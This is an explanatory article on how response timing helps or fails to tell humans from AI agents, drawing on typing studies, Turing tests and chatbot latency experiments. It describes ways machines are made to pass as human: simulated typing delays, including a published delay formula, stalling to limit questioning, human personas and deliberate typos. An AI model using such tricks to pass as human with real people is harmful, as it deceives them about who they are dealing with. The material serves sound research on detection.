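# How timing and asynchrony affect our ability to tell humans from AI agents

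## What can timing reveal about who is replying?

Timing evidence is information about when and how quickly someone or something acts in an online exchange, such as how soon a reply arrives, the typing rhythm behind it, and the hours at which an account is active. People use it informally when they notice that an answer came back too fast for anyone to have typed it, and websites measure it to tell human visitors from programs. The problem of telling them apart is as old as Turing's test, in which a judge questions an unseen person and an unseen machine by text and tries to say which is which. AI agents have made it an everyday problem. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that reads, decides and acts over many steps without a person directing each one. It can answer email, post on a forum or chat, and its wording may give a reader little evidence of whether a person wrote it.

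What timing can reveal about who is replying depends first on the channel. In a synchronous exchange, such as a phone call or a live chat with a shop's help desk, both sides are present and expect a reply within seconds. In an asynchronous exchange, such as email or a forum, a reply may come minutes, hours or days later without seeming odd. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) lists eight properties that a medium may have or lack. A phone call has four: the parties hear each other, each receives words roughly as the other produces them, both can send at once, and the turns stay in order. Typed chat between two terminals keeps the immediacy and the order of turns, and adds a record to reread. Email has only two: the reader can go back over a message, and the writer can revise it in private before sending. Clark and Brennan wrote that delays that would be "crippling in conversation"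 go unnoticed in email.

Avrahami, Fussell and Hudson (2008), in *IM Waiting*, called instant messaging "semi-synchronous" because two people may trade messages at the pace of speech and then, in the same window, leave hours or days between them. So we can't tell from the software alone how quickly to expect a reply.

*Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) studied reply times among more than 2 million Yahoo Mail users. To exclude automatic mail, it included only pairs in which each person had replied to the other at least five times. The most common reply time was two minutes. Half of all replies came within 47 minutes and over 90% within a day, but the mean was more than 19 hours because a few came very late. People took longer to answer messages that arrived at night, and longer replies generally took more time. It is therefore not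 strange for a person to take either two minutes or two days to reply to an email.

### Four kinds of correspondent

Suppose a landlord receives an enquiry about a flat. The sender may be a person writing alone, or a person who asked a chatbot for a draft and pasted it in. It may also be an AI agent that was told a week ago to find a flat and has since written to forty landlords unsupervised, or an agent that handles the correspondence until a person has to take a phone call or prove their identity.

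The division predates language models. In *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts*, Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2012) sorted Twitter users into humans, bots, bot-assisted humans and human-assisted bots. Their bots were simple programs, many of which just reposted news feeds. For their classifier, they merged the two mixed groups into "cyborgs", accounts whose history showed evidence of both a person and a program. That was sensible for their purpose, but the merged label doesn't distinguish people assisted by programs from programs assisted by people.

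Even four cases are a simplification. *AI-Mediated Communication*, by Hancock, Naaman and Levy, describes exchanges between people in which a program modifies, augments or generates messages on someone's behalf. The paper treats the size of the program's contribution and its freedom from supervision as matters of degree. Examples range from correcting spelling to carrying on a conversation with minimal input from the sender.

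Researchers who try to detect AI from text alone have run into the same difficulty. *FAID* (2025) describes joint human and AI authorship as an emerging norm, with people increasingly editing what a model drafted, and *Unibuc* (2026) addresses a detection task with six classes, from fully human to deeply mixed. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a classifier using 14 measures of writing style correctly ranked a human text against an AI-generated one about 97% of the time, but this fell to 80% when the second text was a human one that an AI had edited. EditLens, a different detector, was much better at telling edited text from unedited human text (97%) but had more trouble telling it from AI-generated text (85%).

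Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only, opened in January 2026. Every account was nominally an agent, but people could prompt their agents to post, and a security hole let them post directly under an agent's name. Asking whether an account was human or AI would therefore have revealed little. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examined which agents were acting on their own schedule. From the regularity of the gaps between posts, Li classed 15.3% of 9,838 accounts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and left the other 29.9% in an ambiguous middle range. These labels are inferences from timing, since nobody observed the operators. It is similarly hard to tell who is acting in a marketplace where agents pay people to do tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) notes that a job posted through the channel meant for programs need not come from an autonomous agent, because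 people can use that channel too.

Timing can't fully settle whether a reply comes from a human or an AI, because it mostly shows how a message was sent, and the sender may not have composed it. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer and types it out by hand (copy-typing) produces human key presses and delays, but the words are the chatbot's. Whether that matters depends on what the judge wants to know. A ticket seller trying to stop one buyer from running a thousand accounts may be satisfied that a person is at the keyboard, but an examiner also needs to know who composed the answer.

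### Three time scales

| Time scale | What there is to observe | Who usually sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Single key presses and the gaps between them | The website in whose page the person types |
| Seconds | The response time, from the arrival of a message to the reply | The other party |
| Hours to weeks | When an account is active, and how regularly | The platform |

Different observers have different pieces of this evidence, and one observer seldom has them all. An ordinary web page can record the timing of keystrokes in milliseconds, but the person who later reads the message doesn't see it. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) gave 168,960 volunteers a typing test in the browser and logged when each key was pressed and released, with an expected precision of 10 to 15 milliseconds. The mean inter-keystroke interval,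 the time between one key press and the next, was 239 milliseconds.

The other party to a chat sees the seconds. The website can usually see them as well, since it relays the messages.

Detecting patterns over hours and weeks takes many observations of one account, so the platform is best placed to collect them. Outsiders can also collect them where posts carry public timestamps. Chu and colleagues gathered their Twitter data through the company's public interface. The marketplace study used public posting times and counted quick bursts as a sign of automation; one account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. On Moltbook, regular activity was the sign of an autonomous agent, because the software activated each agent at set intervals of four hours or more. Interpreting a timing pattern therefore requires knowing how people and programs behave on that particular site.

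### Why waiting is easier than hurrying

A person needs some minimum time to read a question, think and type an answer, so a reply that arrives faster than that is evidence of a machine. A slow reply could come from either a person or a machine, because a machine can delay its answer.

An average typist would need about 2 minutes 20 seconds to type a 600-character answer, based on the average speed of about 52 words per minute in the study by Dhakal and colleagues, with a word counted as five characters. The fastest typists in that study reached 120 words per minute or slightly more, and would need about one minute. FCAI's *Smartphone typing speeds catching up with keyboards* (2019), a report from a Finnish AI research centre on a test with more than 37,000 volunteers, gives 85 words per minute as the fastest touchscreen speed, or about 85 seconds for the same answer. The volunteers in both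 studies were copying sentences they were shown. Composing an answer takes longer, and people who visit typing-test sites are probably at least as fast as average.

Suppose a 600-character answer arrives one second after the question. The shortest typical gap between keys in the data of Dhakal and colleagues was about 60 milliseconds, and even at that speed the typing would take 36 seconds, so nobody typed this answer after reading the question. A language model could have produced it. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares the speed of commercial models, listed Celeris-1 as the fastest. It started its answer after 0.58 seconds and finished 500 tokens (a token is a fragment of a word, often about four letters) within 0.9 seconds. But a person could also have pasted in a saved paragraph, as help-desk staff routinely do. The one-second reply therefore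 makes a program likely but doesn't show that an agent is acting alone.

If the same answer took ten minutes to arrive, which would be prompt for an email, several explanations would fit. An average typist could have spent seven and a half minutes thinking and the rest typing. Someone could have put the question to a chatbot, read the output and copied it over. A fast agent could have finished in a second and held the reply back. A slower model could have needed the full ten minutes, because some current models work through a long stretch of hidden reasoning before they answer. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5, at its highest setting, took about 627 seconds to begin answering, so a ten-minute wait would be natural for that model without any deliberate delay.

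The asymmetry can be put as a ratio. The weight of a response time *t* as evidence is

P(*t* | machine) / P(*t* | person),

the probability of that delay if a machine is replying, divided by its probability if a person is. Below the human minimum the bottom of the fraction is close to zero, so the ratio is very large. Above the minimum, an agent that can choose its delay can choose one that people often show, and the ratio moves towards 1, at which point the observation should not change anyone's mind. "Proves nothing" needs one qualification here. If most agents in circulation answer as soon as they can, a slow reply does favour a person somewhat. That advantage lasts only as long as the operators of agents have no reason to add a pause, and it shrinks as slow reasoning models come into wider use.

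Some replies arrive unusually fast but not impossibly fast for a person, so a rule that flags machines by speed needs a time limit. Two numbers describe how well a limit works. The detection rate is the share of machines that the rule flags, and the false positive rate is the share of real people it wrongly flags as machines. Changing the limit to improve one usually worsens the other. A rule that flags any 600-character reply arriving within 30 seconds will almost never flag someone who typed it. Raising the limit to 92 seconds catches slower programs, though no setting catches an agent that waits two hours. The higher limit could also flag the fastest tenth of the typists studied by Dhakal and colleagues, those above about 78 words per minute, if they started at once and knew what to say.

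The detection and false-alarm rates also depend on how testers classify mixed cases, such as a person who pastes a chatbot's draft one second after the question arrives. If the test flags that reply, a ticket seller checking that buyers are human would count a false alarm, while an examiner checking for AI-written answers would count a detection. A published accuracy figure therefore means little unless readers know how the testers counted such cases.

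Even a small false positive rate can do a lot of harm when most users are people. On a site with 10,000 human visitors and 100 agents, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 90 agents and 100 people, so more than half of those flagged would be people.

### What an asynchronous channel takes away

Recipients first lose sight of the writing process. Clark and Brennan mention a chat program of their time that showed each party's text to the other letter by letter, including misspellings and backspacing. Most chat programs now send only finished lines, and email sends only finished letters. The recipient can't see how many times the writer redrafted the message, if at all, though the company that supplies the compose window could still log the key presses.

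Email also removes most of the timing measurements. The recipient has only one number per message, the gap between sending and reply, which combines the time spent writing with sleep, meetings, other mail and reluctance to answer. These are hard to separate even in messaging. Avrahami and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people were doing something else during 86% of their conversations. Email threads also tend to be short. Half of those that Kooti and colleagues reconstructed had no more than two messages, so the person who wrote first has only one response time to judge by.

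Live chat also lets a judge who doubts an answer ask a follow-up, get a reply within seconds, and then ask another question that depends on that reply. By email, at the median pace of 47 minutes a reply, ten such questions would take almost eight hours. During each gap, the correspondent can look something up, run the question through a model or pass the keyboard to someone else without the delay looking unusual.

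## What part has timing played in Turing tests?

A Turing test lets the judge do most of what email prevents, such as seeing how long an answer takes and following up at once. Entrants therefore have to decide when their machine should answer as well as what it should say, and organizers have to decide how much of the timing the judge can see.

### Turing's pauses

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine. He wanted the answers typewritten so that tone of voice wouldn't help the interrogator. He thought it best to connect the rooms by teleprinter, a typewriter that sends its text down a wire, but also allowed an intermediary to repeat the questions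 and answers. The choice affects timing, though Turing did not remark on it. An interrogator using a teleprinter can notice how long each answer takes, whereas an intermediary adds delays of their own.

Two of Turing's sample answers come after a pause. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness waits about 30 seconds and replies 105621. Asked for a move in a simple chess position, the witness takes 15 seconds and finds checkmate. The correct sum is 105721, and someone who forgot to carry a one into the hundreds column would get 105621. Turing did not say whether a person or a machine was answering, but the pause and the error together look like a person doing arithmetic.

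Turing knew that people and machines differed most in arithmetic. He wrote that a man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away at once by "slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic". Some critics thought that a machine would give itself away by never getting a sum wrong, and Turing replied that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose. He didn't add that it should also answer slowly, although the 30-second pause in his example would also help disguise it. When he did discuss speed, he was concerned that a machine might be too slow. He argued that a digital computer could imitate another machine only if it had enough storage and worked fast enough.

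The five-minute limit in many later tests comes from a prediction Turing made, not from the rules of his game. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification "after five minutes of questioning". He sounded more cautious in a 1952 BBC radio discussion, where he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

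In the same broadcast Turing said that the machine was "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". Waiting before answering an easy sum would be one such trick. One objection to the test is that a machine could pass without thinking, by searching a huge store of ready-made conversations for a reply that fits. Newman and Turing pointed out in the discussion that such a search might take "thousands of millions of years". The test therefore relies on a time limit even when nobody measures response times, because a judge would not wait that long for a reply.

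### Typing tricks at the Loebner Prize

The Loebner Prize, first held in 1991, was a yearly contest in which judges questioned chatbots in a simplified Turing test. No program won the grand prize, which was reserved for one that reliably fooled the judges. The programs mostly matched patterns in the judge's sentences and returned prepared replies, so their programmers looked for ways to make them seem human that didn't require understanding.

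Some chatbots imitated human typing. Michael Mauldin's Julia added delays and left some errors in its text, as Pereira, Coheur and colleagues recount in *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016). Philip Maymin's 1995 contest entry went much further, typing so slowly that a judge could ask it only one or two questions. Pereira and colleagues, who take this story from a 1997 account by Hutchens, observe that slowing the exchange also means fewer mistakes.

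The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a session lasts *T* seconds, the judge needs *q* seconds to read a reply and write the next question, and the machine takes *r* seconds to respond. The judge then gets about

*n* = *T* / (*q* + *r*)

questions. If each question has the same independent chance *p* of exposing the machine, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a judge has five minutes, needs 15 seconds per question, and has a 10% chance of catching the machine with each one. A machine that responds in 10 seconds faces 12 questions, and the judge has a 72% chance of catching it. If it takes a minute to give answers of the same quality, it faces four questions and the chance drops to 34%. At two and a quarter minutes per reply, the judge has time for only two questions, as in Maymin's case, and the chance is 19%.

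Real judges would not behave quite like this. A judge who expects to ask few questions may choose harder ones, and extreme slowness can itself arouse suspicion. A judge questioning two witnesses at once can question one while waiting for the other, although the slow witness still has fewer answers to get wrong.

A program can also use up the judge's time by talking. Converse, which won the contest in 1997, opened by asking the judge about a story on the previous night's news and then kept to that subject. It convinced one judge for the first five minutes. A test with a short time limit therefore also has to control the pace and turn-taking, because otherwise a program can benefit from stalling.

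### Tests with language models

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game by the company AI21 Labs that more than 1.5 million people played in its first month. Each player chatted for two minutes with another player or a language model, then guessed which it was. The two sides took turns sending messages of up to 100 characters. They had 20 seconds to write and send each one, so nobody could stall as Maymin's program did. A typical chat had four or five messages from each side.

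The same 20 seconds forced human players to be brief. Filling a 100-character message in that time takes 60 words a minute with no pause for thought, and volunteers in the large typing study by Dhakal and colleagues averaged about 52 when only copying text. An instant answer could have given a bot away, so the designers added a delay that imitated human typing speed. They also programmed some bots to leave a chat that had become repetitive or offensive, so a sudden silence was weak evidence of whether the other player was a human or a bot.

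Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, allowed more time in their three tests, which all had a limit of five minutes and messages of up to 300 characters. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) used a public website and tried dozens of prompts, the written instructions for how a model should behave. Each judge questioned a single witness, either a person or a program. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) kept that format but recruited 500 paid participants, assigned them to roles at random and let each play once.

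The third test, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), was closer to Turing's game because each judge questioned a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, and then decided which was human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games by 284 people (126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid participants recruited online). All three tests included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak program.

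The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the witness for a human.

| Test | Format | ELIZA | AI witness | Human witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues, 2023 | Two minutes, one partner | Not included | 40% (all bots) | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2023 | Five minutes, one witness | 22% | 50% (GPT-4, best prompt) | 66% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | Five minutes, one witness | 22% | 54% (GPT-4) | 67% |
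| Jones and Bergen, 2025 | Five minutes, two witnesses side by side | 23% | 73% (GPT-4.5) | 27% (against GPT-4.5) |

Players of *Human or Not?* guessed correctly in 68% of games overall, and in 60% of those against a bot. In the 2025 tests, the judge had to choose between two witnesses, so the figures mean something different from the rest. GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, scored 73%, which means that judges picked it as the human nearly three times as often as the real person beside it.

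That score depended on prompting the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When GPT-4.5 received only a minimal instruction to convince the judge it was human, judges chose it as the human in 36% of games. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 38% of games without the persona and 56% with it.

Jones and Bergen applied the same delay rule to every program in the 2025 test. ELIZA's replies came at the same simulated typing speed as GPT-4.5's, yet judges rejected ELIZA about three times in four, so a human pace is not enough to make a poor program pass. The rule also cannot explain the gap between 36% without the persona and 73% with it, because it was the same in both cases. The actual waits may have differed a little, since the persona called for very short messages and short messages went out sooner.

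### How long the machines waited

Jones and Bergen published the rule. In seconds, the delay before each message was

1 + N(0.3, 0.03) × *n* + N(0.03, 0.003) × *m* + Γ(2.5, 0.25),

where *n* is the number of characters in the reply and *m* the number in the message before it. N(0.3, 0.03) stands for a random draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Γ is a gamma distribution, which produces mostly short values and now and then a long one.

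The first term is a minimum wait of one second. The second simulates typing at about 0.3 seconds per character, or 40 words a minute. The third simulates reading at ten times that speed, or 400 words a minute. The gamma term represents thinking time.

If the judge sends a 40-character question and the model has a 30-character reply, the delay is a minimum of 1 second, plus about 9 seconds for typing and 1.2 for reading. That makes about 11 seconds, plus the thinking time. Random variation in typing speed typically changes this by just under a second. The average typist in Dhakal and colleagues' study would need about 7 seconds to copy the same 30 characters, so the simulated typist is slower than average, which is reasonable for someone who is also composing the reply.

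It is less clear how much thinking time the rule added, because Jones and Bergen did not specify whether 0.25 is the gamma distribution's scale or its rate, and statisticians use both conventions. The average is about 0.6 seconds if 0.25 is the scale, or 10 seconds if it is the rate, in which case the whole reply takes about 21 seconds. The researchers built their site in Python, whose standard gamma functions expect a scale, which favours the shorter figure, though 0.6 seconds is not much time to think.

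The typing speed in the 2023 test is similarly unclear. In the main text, Jones and Bergen gave it as 0.3 seconds per character, but in an appendix they wrote that they generally set it to 0.03, which would be 400 words a minute. The second number is probably a misprint, because the models' prompt also gave the speed as about 0.3 seconds per character.

Under a rule of this kind, a message of the full 300 characters would take about a minute and a half to arrive, nearly a third of the session. The prompt included a warning about the delay, a reminder that the judge was waiting and an instruction to keep most messages under 30 characters. Short messages save time, but they also give the judge less text to examine. Imitating typing speed may therefore have affected what the models wrote as well as when their messages appeared.

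The rule also ignores how hard the question is. If two questions are equally long, a 30-character answer to a difficult sum arrives, on average, as soon as a 30-character joke. Turing's witness took twice as long over the addition as over the chess move. A judge might therefore be able to identify a machine that uses this rule by comparing its delays on easy and hard questions, which is the idea behind Robert French's proposed reaction-time test.

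Jones and Bergen took other precautions besides the delay. Ordinary messaging apps show when the other person starts to type, which would have been a clue to whether the witness was human. In all three tests, they replaced this indicator with a "typing" animation that began automatically after two to five seconds for both human and AI witnesses, whether or not anyone had started typing. They also blocked pasting, so a human witness could not produce a long paragraph instantly.

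The wait before a game could also have revealed whether the opponent was an AI, because finding a second person online takes time and a program is always available. In the two-party tests, Jones and Bergen therefore delayed each game against an AI by the average time the last five human pairings had taken. This wasn't enough on the public website, where some players met one program after another when few people were online and began to assume that everyone was a program. Jones and Bergen discarded 2,104 of 6,845 games because the judge's last three opponents had all been AI.

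The models also had to be given the time, because a judge might ask what time it was or how long the game had left. Players of *Human or Not?* treated a mention of the on-screen timer as proof of a human, since they didn't expect a language model to have access to it. Jones and Bergen gave each model the number of minutes remaining and the current time in the city where it was supposed to live. They chose the city partly by its local time, so that it was less likely to be somewhere most people were asleep.

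### What judges went by

Judges did use timing, but they disagreed about whether a delay suggested a human or an AI. Jones and Bergen reproduce two incorrect verdicts from the 2024 test that judges gave with 100% confidence. One judge decided that GPT-4 was human because it had taken a while, apparently to look up Addis Ababa on Google. Another decided that a real person was an AI, partly because of the long waits and partly because the witness would not say where they grew up.

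Some judges in the 2023 test gave slow replies as a reason for thinking a witness was human. They did so about equally often for people and programs, which Jones and Bergen took as a sign that the delay was well calibrated. This is fairly weak evidence because it comes from the minority of judges who explained their verdicts, not from a comparison of the delays themselves. But if people and programs were slow equally often, slowness had a likelihood ratio of about 1, and judges who relied on it were guessing.

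Wording mattered more to most judges than timing did. In 2024, 43% of the reasons judges gave concerned style, such as spelling, capital letters and tone, and 24% concerned personality or emotion. In 2025, style was again the largest group, at 27%, followed by the way the conversation went, at 23%. That second group covers response timing as well as evasiveness, flow and who introduced new topics.

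The reasons judges gave most often were not the most reliable. In the 2025 test, verdicts were most often right when the judge cited how directly a witness handled questions or something the witness didn't know. One judge picked the human because that witness had made an error. The error is similar to the wrong sum in Turing's example, but by 2025 judges were looking for gaps in a witness's knowledge.

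Judges made small talk in 61% of the 2025 games. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or told it to ignore its instructions. Questions about the weather and human experience were among the least useful. In the 2024 test, by contrast, judges who asked about human experience were right 75% of the time, and those who asked about logic or mathematics were right 78% of the time. The models, the prompts and the format all changed between the two tests, so a question that helped judges identify one model may be of little help with the next.

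In *Human or Not?*, players who commented on spelling recognised a bot in only 54.7% of cases, below the overall rate of 60%, probably because they took typing errors as a human trait and the designers had told some bots to make them. Players did better when they made requests that a chatbot would normally refuse (64.9%) or asked about geopolitical conflicts (68%). These are correlations, and the people who chose the better questions may have been better judges anyway. Jones and Bergen note that people who accused their partner of being an AI in their 2024 test were 80% accurate, but may have made the accusation after they had already worked it out.

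### What equal timing leaves unknown

These researchers tried to keep timing from giving the models away. That was sensible for their purpose, since a 300-character answer after one second would have ended most games. Judges who could see only the text and a human-looking pace did not reliably pick out the best models, but the results don't show how much the pace contributed. GPT-4.5 might have done nearly as well with instant replies, or it might have lost almost every game.

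To measure how delay affects verdicts, an experimenter would have to keep the model and prompt fixed, assign different delays at random and compare the verdicts. The 2023 test comes closest, because Jones and Bergen changed the delay formula while it was running. But they didn't assign the formulas to players at random, and they introduced locations and local time at around the same point. Comparing early and late games therefore wouldn't separate the effect of the new formula from the effects of the other changes.

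Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, object to the fixed turns, message limits and deliberate delays of *Human or Not?*. They argue that these precautions made people and programs artificially alike, and that the game measured how well its designers could deceive. The objection has some force if the aim is to measure intelligence. It is weaker if the aim is to learn whether people can recognise an AI online, because anyone who wants to deceive them can add a delay too, and Turing allowed such tricks from the start. The results then apply to programs whose operators take that trouble, and people should do better against programs that answer as soon as they can.

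Rahimov and colleagues also compared two formats. In the first, each participant chatted for two minutes with a single partner, which was always an AI. In the second, each participant had five minutes with a person and an AI side by side. Accuracy rose from 68% in the first format to 93% in the second when the model had no special instructions, and from 44% to 71% when its prompt told it to act human. The second format gave participants three more minutes, but also a real person to compare with, a quiz on the instructions and a bonus for a right answer, and any of these could have helped. The groups were small, with 29 to 41 people in each, and the study used a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. The paper doesn't describe any added delay, so quick replies may have helped participants identify the AI in both formats.

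The number of questions is a more likely cause than the time limit itself. Rahimov and colleagues counted about 14 messages per conversation in their five-minute test, while the 2025 test by Jones and Bergen, also five minutes long, had a median of about eight. That is roughly seven questions per conversation in the first test and four in the second. By the arithmetic above, if each question had a 10% chance of exposing the machine, a judge would catch it about 52% of the time with seven questions and 34% with four.

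A longer time limit helps only judges who use the extra time, and some stop early. In the 2023 test, only 30% of games ran the full five minutes, and 32% ended in under two.

Judges had more time in two other tests that Rahimov and colleagues summarise. Restrepo Echavarría held sessions of about seven minutes over WhatsApp, and judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine out of ten. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and judges identified GPT-4 Turbo in 97% of cases. Without a limit, typing slowly doesn't help a program, because a patient judge can keep asking questions. The 97% can't be compared directly with the 73% for GPT-4.5, a newer model with a persona that Jones and Bergen chose because it did best in earlier trials.

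## How do people interpret a fast or a slow reply?

The Turing-test studies never isolated the effect of delay, but some chatbot researchers have assigned delays at random and asked people what they thought of the replies. Most of these participants knew they were talking to a program, so the experiments are better evidence of how good a reply seemed than of whether it seemed human. A delay could affect any one of three judgments without affecting the others: whether the partner is human, whether it considered the question carefully, and whether its answer is useful. For example, an instant reply giving a train time is useful even though it is obviously automatic, and a pause can make a program seem to have thought carefully without making it seem human.

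### Two, nine and twenty seconds

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), an experiment led from New York University, tested the last two judgments. The participants were 240 US adults who already used AI assistants at least once a month. About half did creative tasks with a chatbot's help, such as writing a slogan or filling in the missing middle of an article. The rest did advice tasks, such as weighing a promotion against a new job. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers delayed the first word of each answer by 2, 9 or 20 seconds, keeping the delay the same for each participant throughout. The rest of the answer then appeared at the same speed in every group.

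Participants then rated the answers on seven scales from 1 to 7. Thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 after two-second waits, 6.09 after nine seconds and 6.11 after twenty. Usefulness averaged 6.19 after two seconds and was highest after nine, at 6.44. The twenty-second group rated usefulness lower than the nine-second group did, but its ratings didn't differ reliably from those of either other group.

These effects were small. Ratings of thoughtfulness and usefulness each differed by about 0.3 standard deviations between the two-second and nine-second delays. Partial eta squared, the share of variation that delay explains after setting aside the effect of the task, was 0.037 for thoughtfulness and 0.032 for usefulness. The type of task had a much larger effect on usefulness (0.13). Delay had no reliable effect on trust, clarity or the other three ratings, and people sent about as many prompts whether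 they waited two seconds or twenty.

About 27% of participants reported a delay when the reply took two seconds, 66% when it took nine and 82% when it took twenty. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 45% said it made little or no difference, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 14% suspected a technical problem.

Participants wrote their own prompts, so the chatbot's answers varied even though the model was the same at every speed. WSN, the university's student newspaper, incorrectly reported that the answers were identical. Random assignment should even out these differences between groups. However, Tan and colleagues also excluded 63 people whose typical delay ran more than 20% over the intended one, which could have made the groups less comparable. Nine seconds was the best of the three delays tested, but an untested delay might be better.

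### Watching an answer appear

How an answer appears on the screen can matter more than the wait. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared as the model wrote it, or replayed a stored one, which appeared in full within a fraction of a second.

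The same 265 texts won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually on screen and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters more often called the instant versions superficial or incorrect.

When answers appeared gradually on screen, visitors gave slower ones no detectable extra credit. Chen and colleagues compared similar answers that differed in speed because the model provider's servers were sometimes busy, and could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. Each doubling also made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question.

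This seems to conflict with the thoughtfulness ratings in the New York experiment, but Tan and colleagues varied only the silence before the first word, and their participants rated one assistant instead of choosing between two. Both results would fit if people mark down an answer that seems effortless but give little credit for extra time after that. Thoughtfulness ratings hardly rose between delays of nine and twenty seconds. Chen and colleagues report that Buell and Norton found people valued a travel website more when they could watch it searching, but tended to value it less as the wait grew from 10 to 60 seconds.

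The 57% and 29% figures are not a reliable guide to a chat with a stranger, because chatbot users are used to seeing text appear gradually, whereas most messaging apps deliver a person's message all at once.

### Does a pause seem human?

The experiments closest to this question come from customer service. In *Faster is Not Always Better*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018) compared a chatbot that replied almost instantly with one whose delay depended on the complexity of its reply and of the message before it. The delayed version seemed more human and left people more satisfied, but the sample was small (79 people).

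A larger laboratory experiment in *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2022) complicated that result. The 202 participants, mostly students in their twenties, asked a chatbot about a cheaper mobile phone plan. The chatbot replied either within 0.4 seconds or after an average of 2.3 seconds. Participants then rated its "social presence", a sense of human contact and warmth, from 1 to 7.

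| Participants | Instant reply | Delayed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Had never used a chatbot | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| Had used one before | 4.25 | 3.74 |

Delaying the chatbot's replies raised social presence for novices and lowered it for experienced users. Gnewuch and colleagues attribute this to novices expecting the pace of a chat with a person, while experienced users expect a chatbot to answer at once and find a pause odd. Both groups rated the delayed chatbot similarly, but experienced users rated the instant one higher than novices did.

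They offer users' experience with chatbots as an explanation for conflicts among earlier findings. In studies they review, Schanke and colleagues found that a chatbot delayed to a typing speed of 70 words a minute was less likeable than an instant one, and Holtgraves and colleagues found that instant replies gave people a better impression of the chatbot's personality. Experience may account for some of the conflict, but researchers can't assign it at random, and more than half of the "experienced" users in the 2022 experiment had used chatbots only once or twice a year.

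Experience also can't be the whole explanation, because all of Tan and colleagues' participants used AI regularly and still rated the slower answers as more thoughtful. People's expectations of the particular system probably matter too. A language model asked to assess a career decision might plausibly need more time than a phone-plan chatbot that gives stock answers. Efendić and colleagues, whose work Chen and colleagues summarise, found that people judged slow predictions from an algorithm to be less accurate, apparently because they thought prediction should be easy for it. These differing expectations may be why there is no agreed ideal delay. *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience* reviews earlier work and puts the best delay at about one second, far below the nine seconds that did best in New York.

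None of these ratings measures whether people thought their partner was human. Gnewuch and colleagues told their 2022 participants that they would be talking to a chatbot, so someone who felt "human contact" had not mistaken it for a person. In *Beyond Words*, Zhou and Hu (2024) raise the same objection to earlier research on delays. In their preliminary experiment, people compared three chatbots that used the same model and showed their typing live. The one that only hesitated ranked last, and participants called it "robotic". They preferred one that hesitated and also went back to edit its words, which suggests that pauses alone don't make typing look human.

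In a field experiment by Zhang and Narayandas, also summarised by Chen and colleagues, customers came closer to judging whether they were talking to a human or a chatbot. After a chatbot failed to understand them, they were passed to human staff who used AI to help write replies. When the replies came unusually fast, the customers took this as a sign that they were still talking to a chatbot, and their mood worsened. They had in effect mistaken a person for a chatbot, though the earlier failure had given them a reason to be suspicious.

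### Does a uniform delay mark a bot?

People are often advised to suspect a bot if every reply takes the same time. This advice rests on a sound observation that people can't repeat an action with exactly the same timing even when they try (*Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*). IO+'s *Response time variability in robots can be perceived as human-like* reports an Italian experiment in which people performed a task with a humanoid robot. Human-like variation in the robot's response times made it seem human.

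In text chat, people may not notice whether a chatbot's delay is fixed or varies with the message. Within their delayed condition, Gnewuch and colleagues gave 63 participants a fixed delay of 2.3 seconds before every message. For the other 72, the delay ranged from zero for a simple greeting to about four seconds for a more complex sentence. The two groups gave similar ratings for speed, social presence and willingness to use the chatbot. With groups of this size, the study could easily have missed an effect smaller than about half a standard deviation, and these participants had no reason to look for a bot. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a uniform delay feels wrong to an ordinary user.

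Someone who wanted to test for uniformity would need to know how much human reply times vary. Jacquet, Baratgin and Jamet (2019), in *Cooperation in Online Conversations*, measured this in a mock Turing test. Each of 86 participants chatted with two partners and tried to identify the AI, but the same psychology student played both. The researchers didn't vary the student's delay. They timed the participants, and from the conversations in which the student answered normally they estimated a typical reply time in seconds:

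*D* = 0.15*E* + 0.36*R* − 0.0004*ER* + 9.2,

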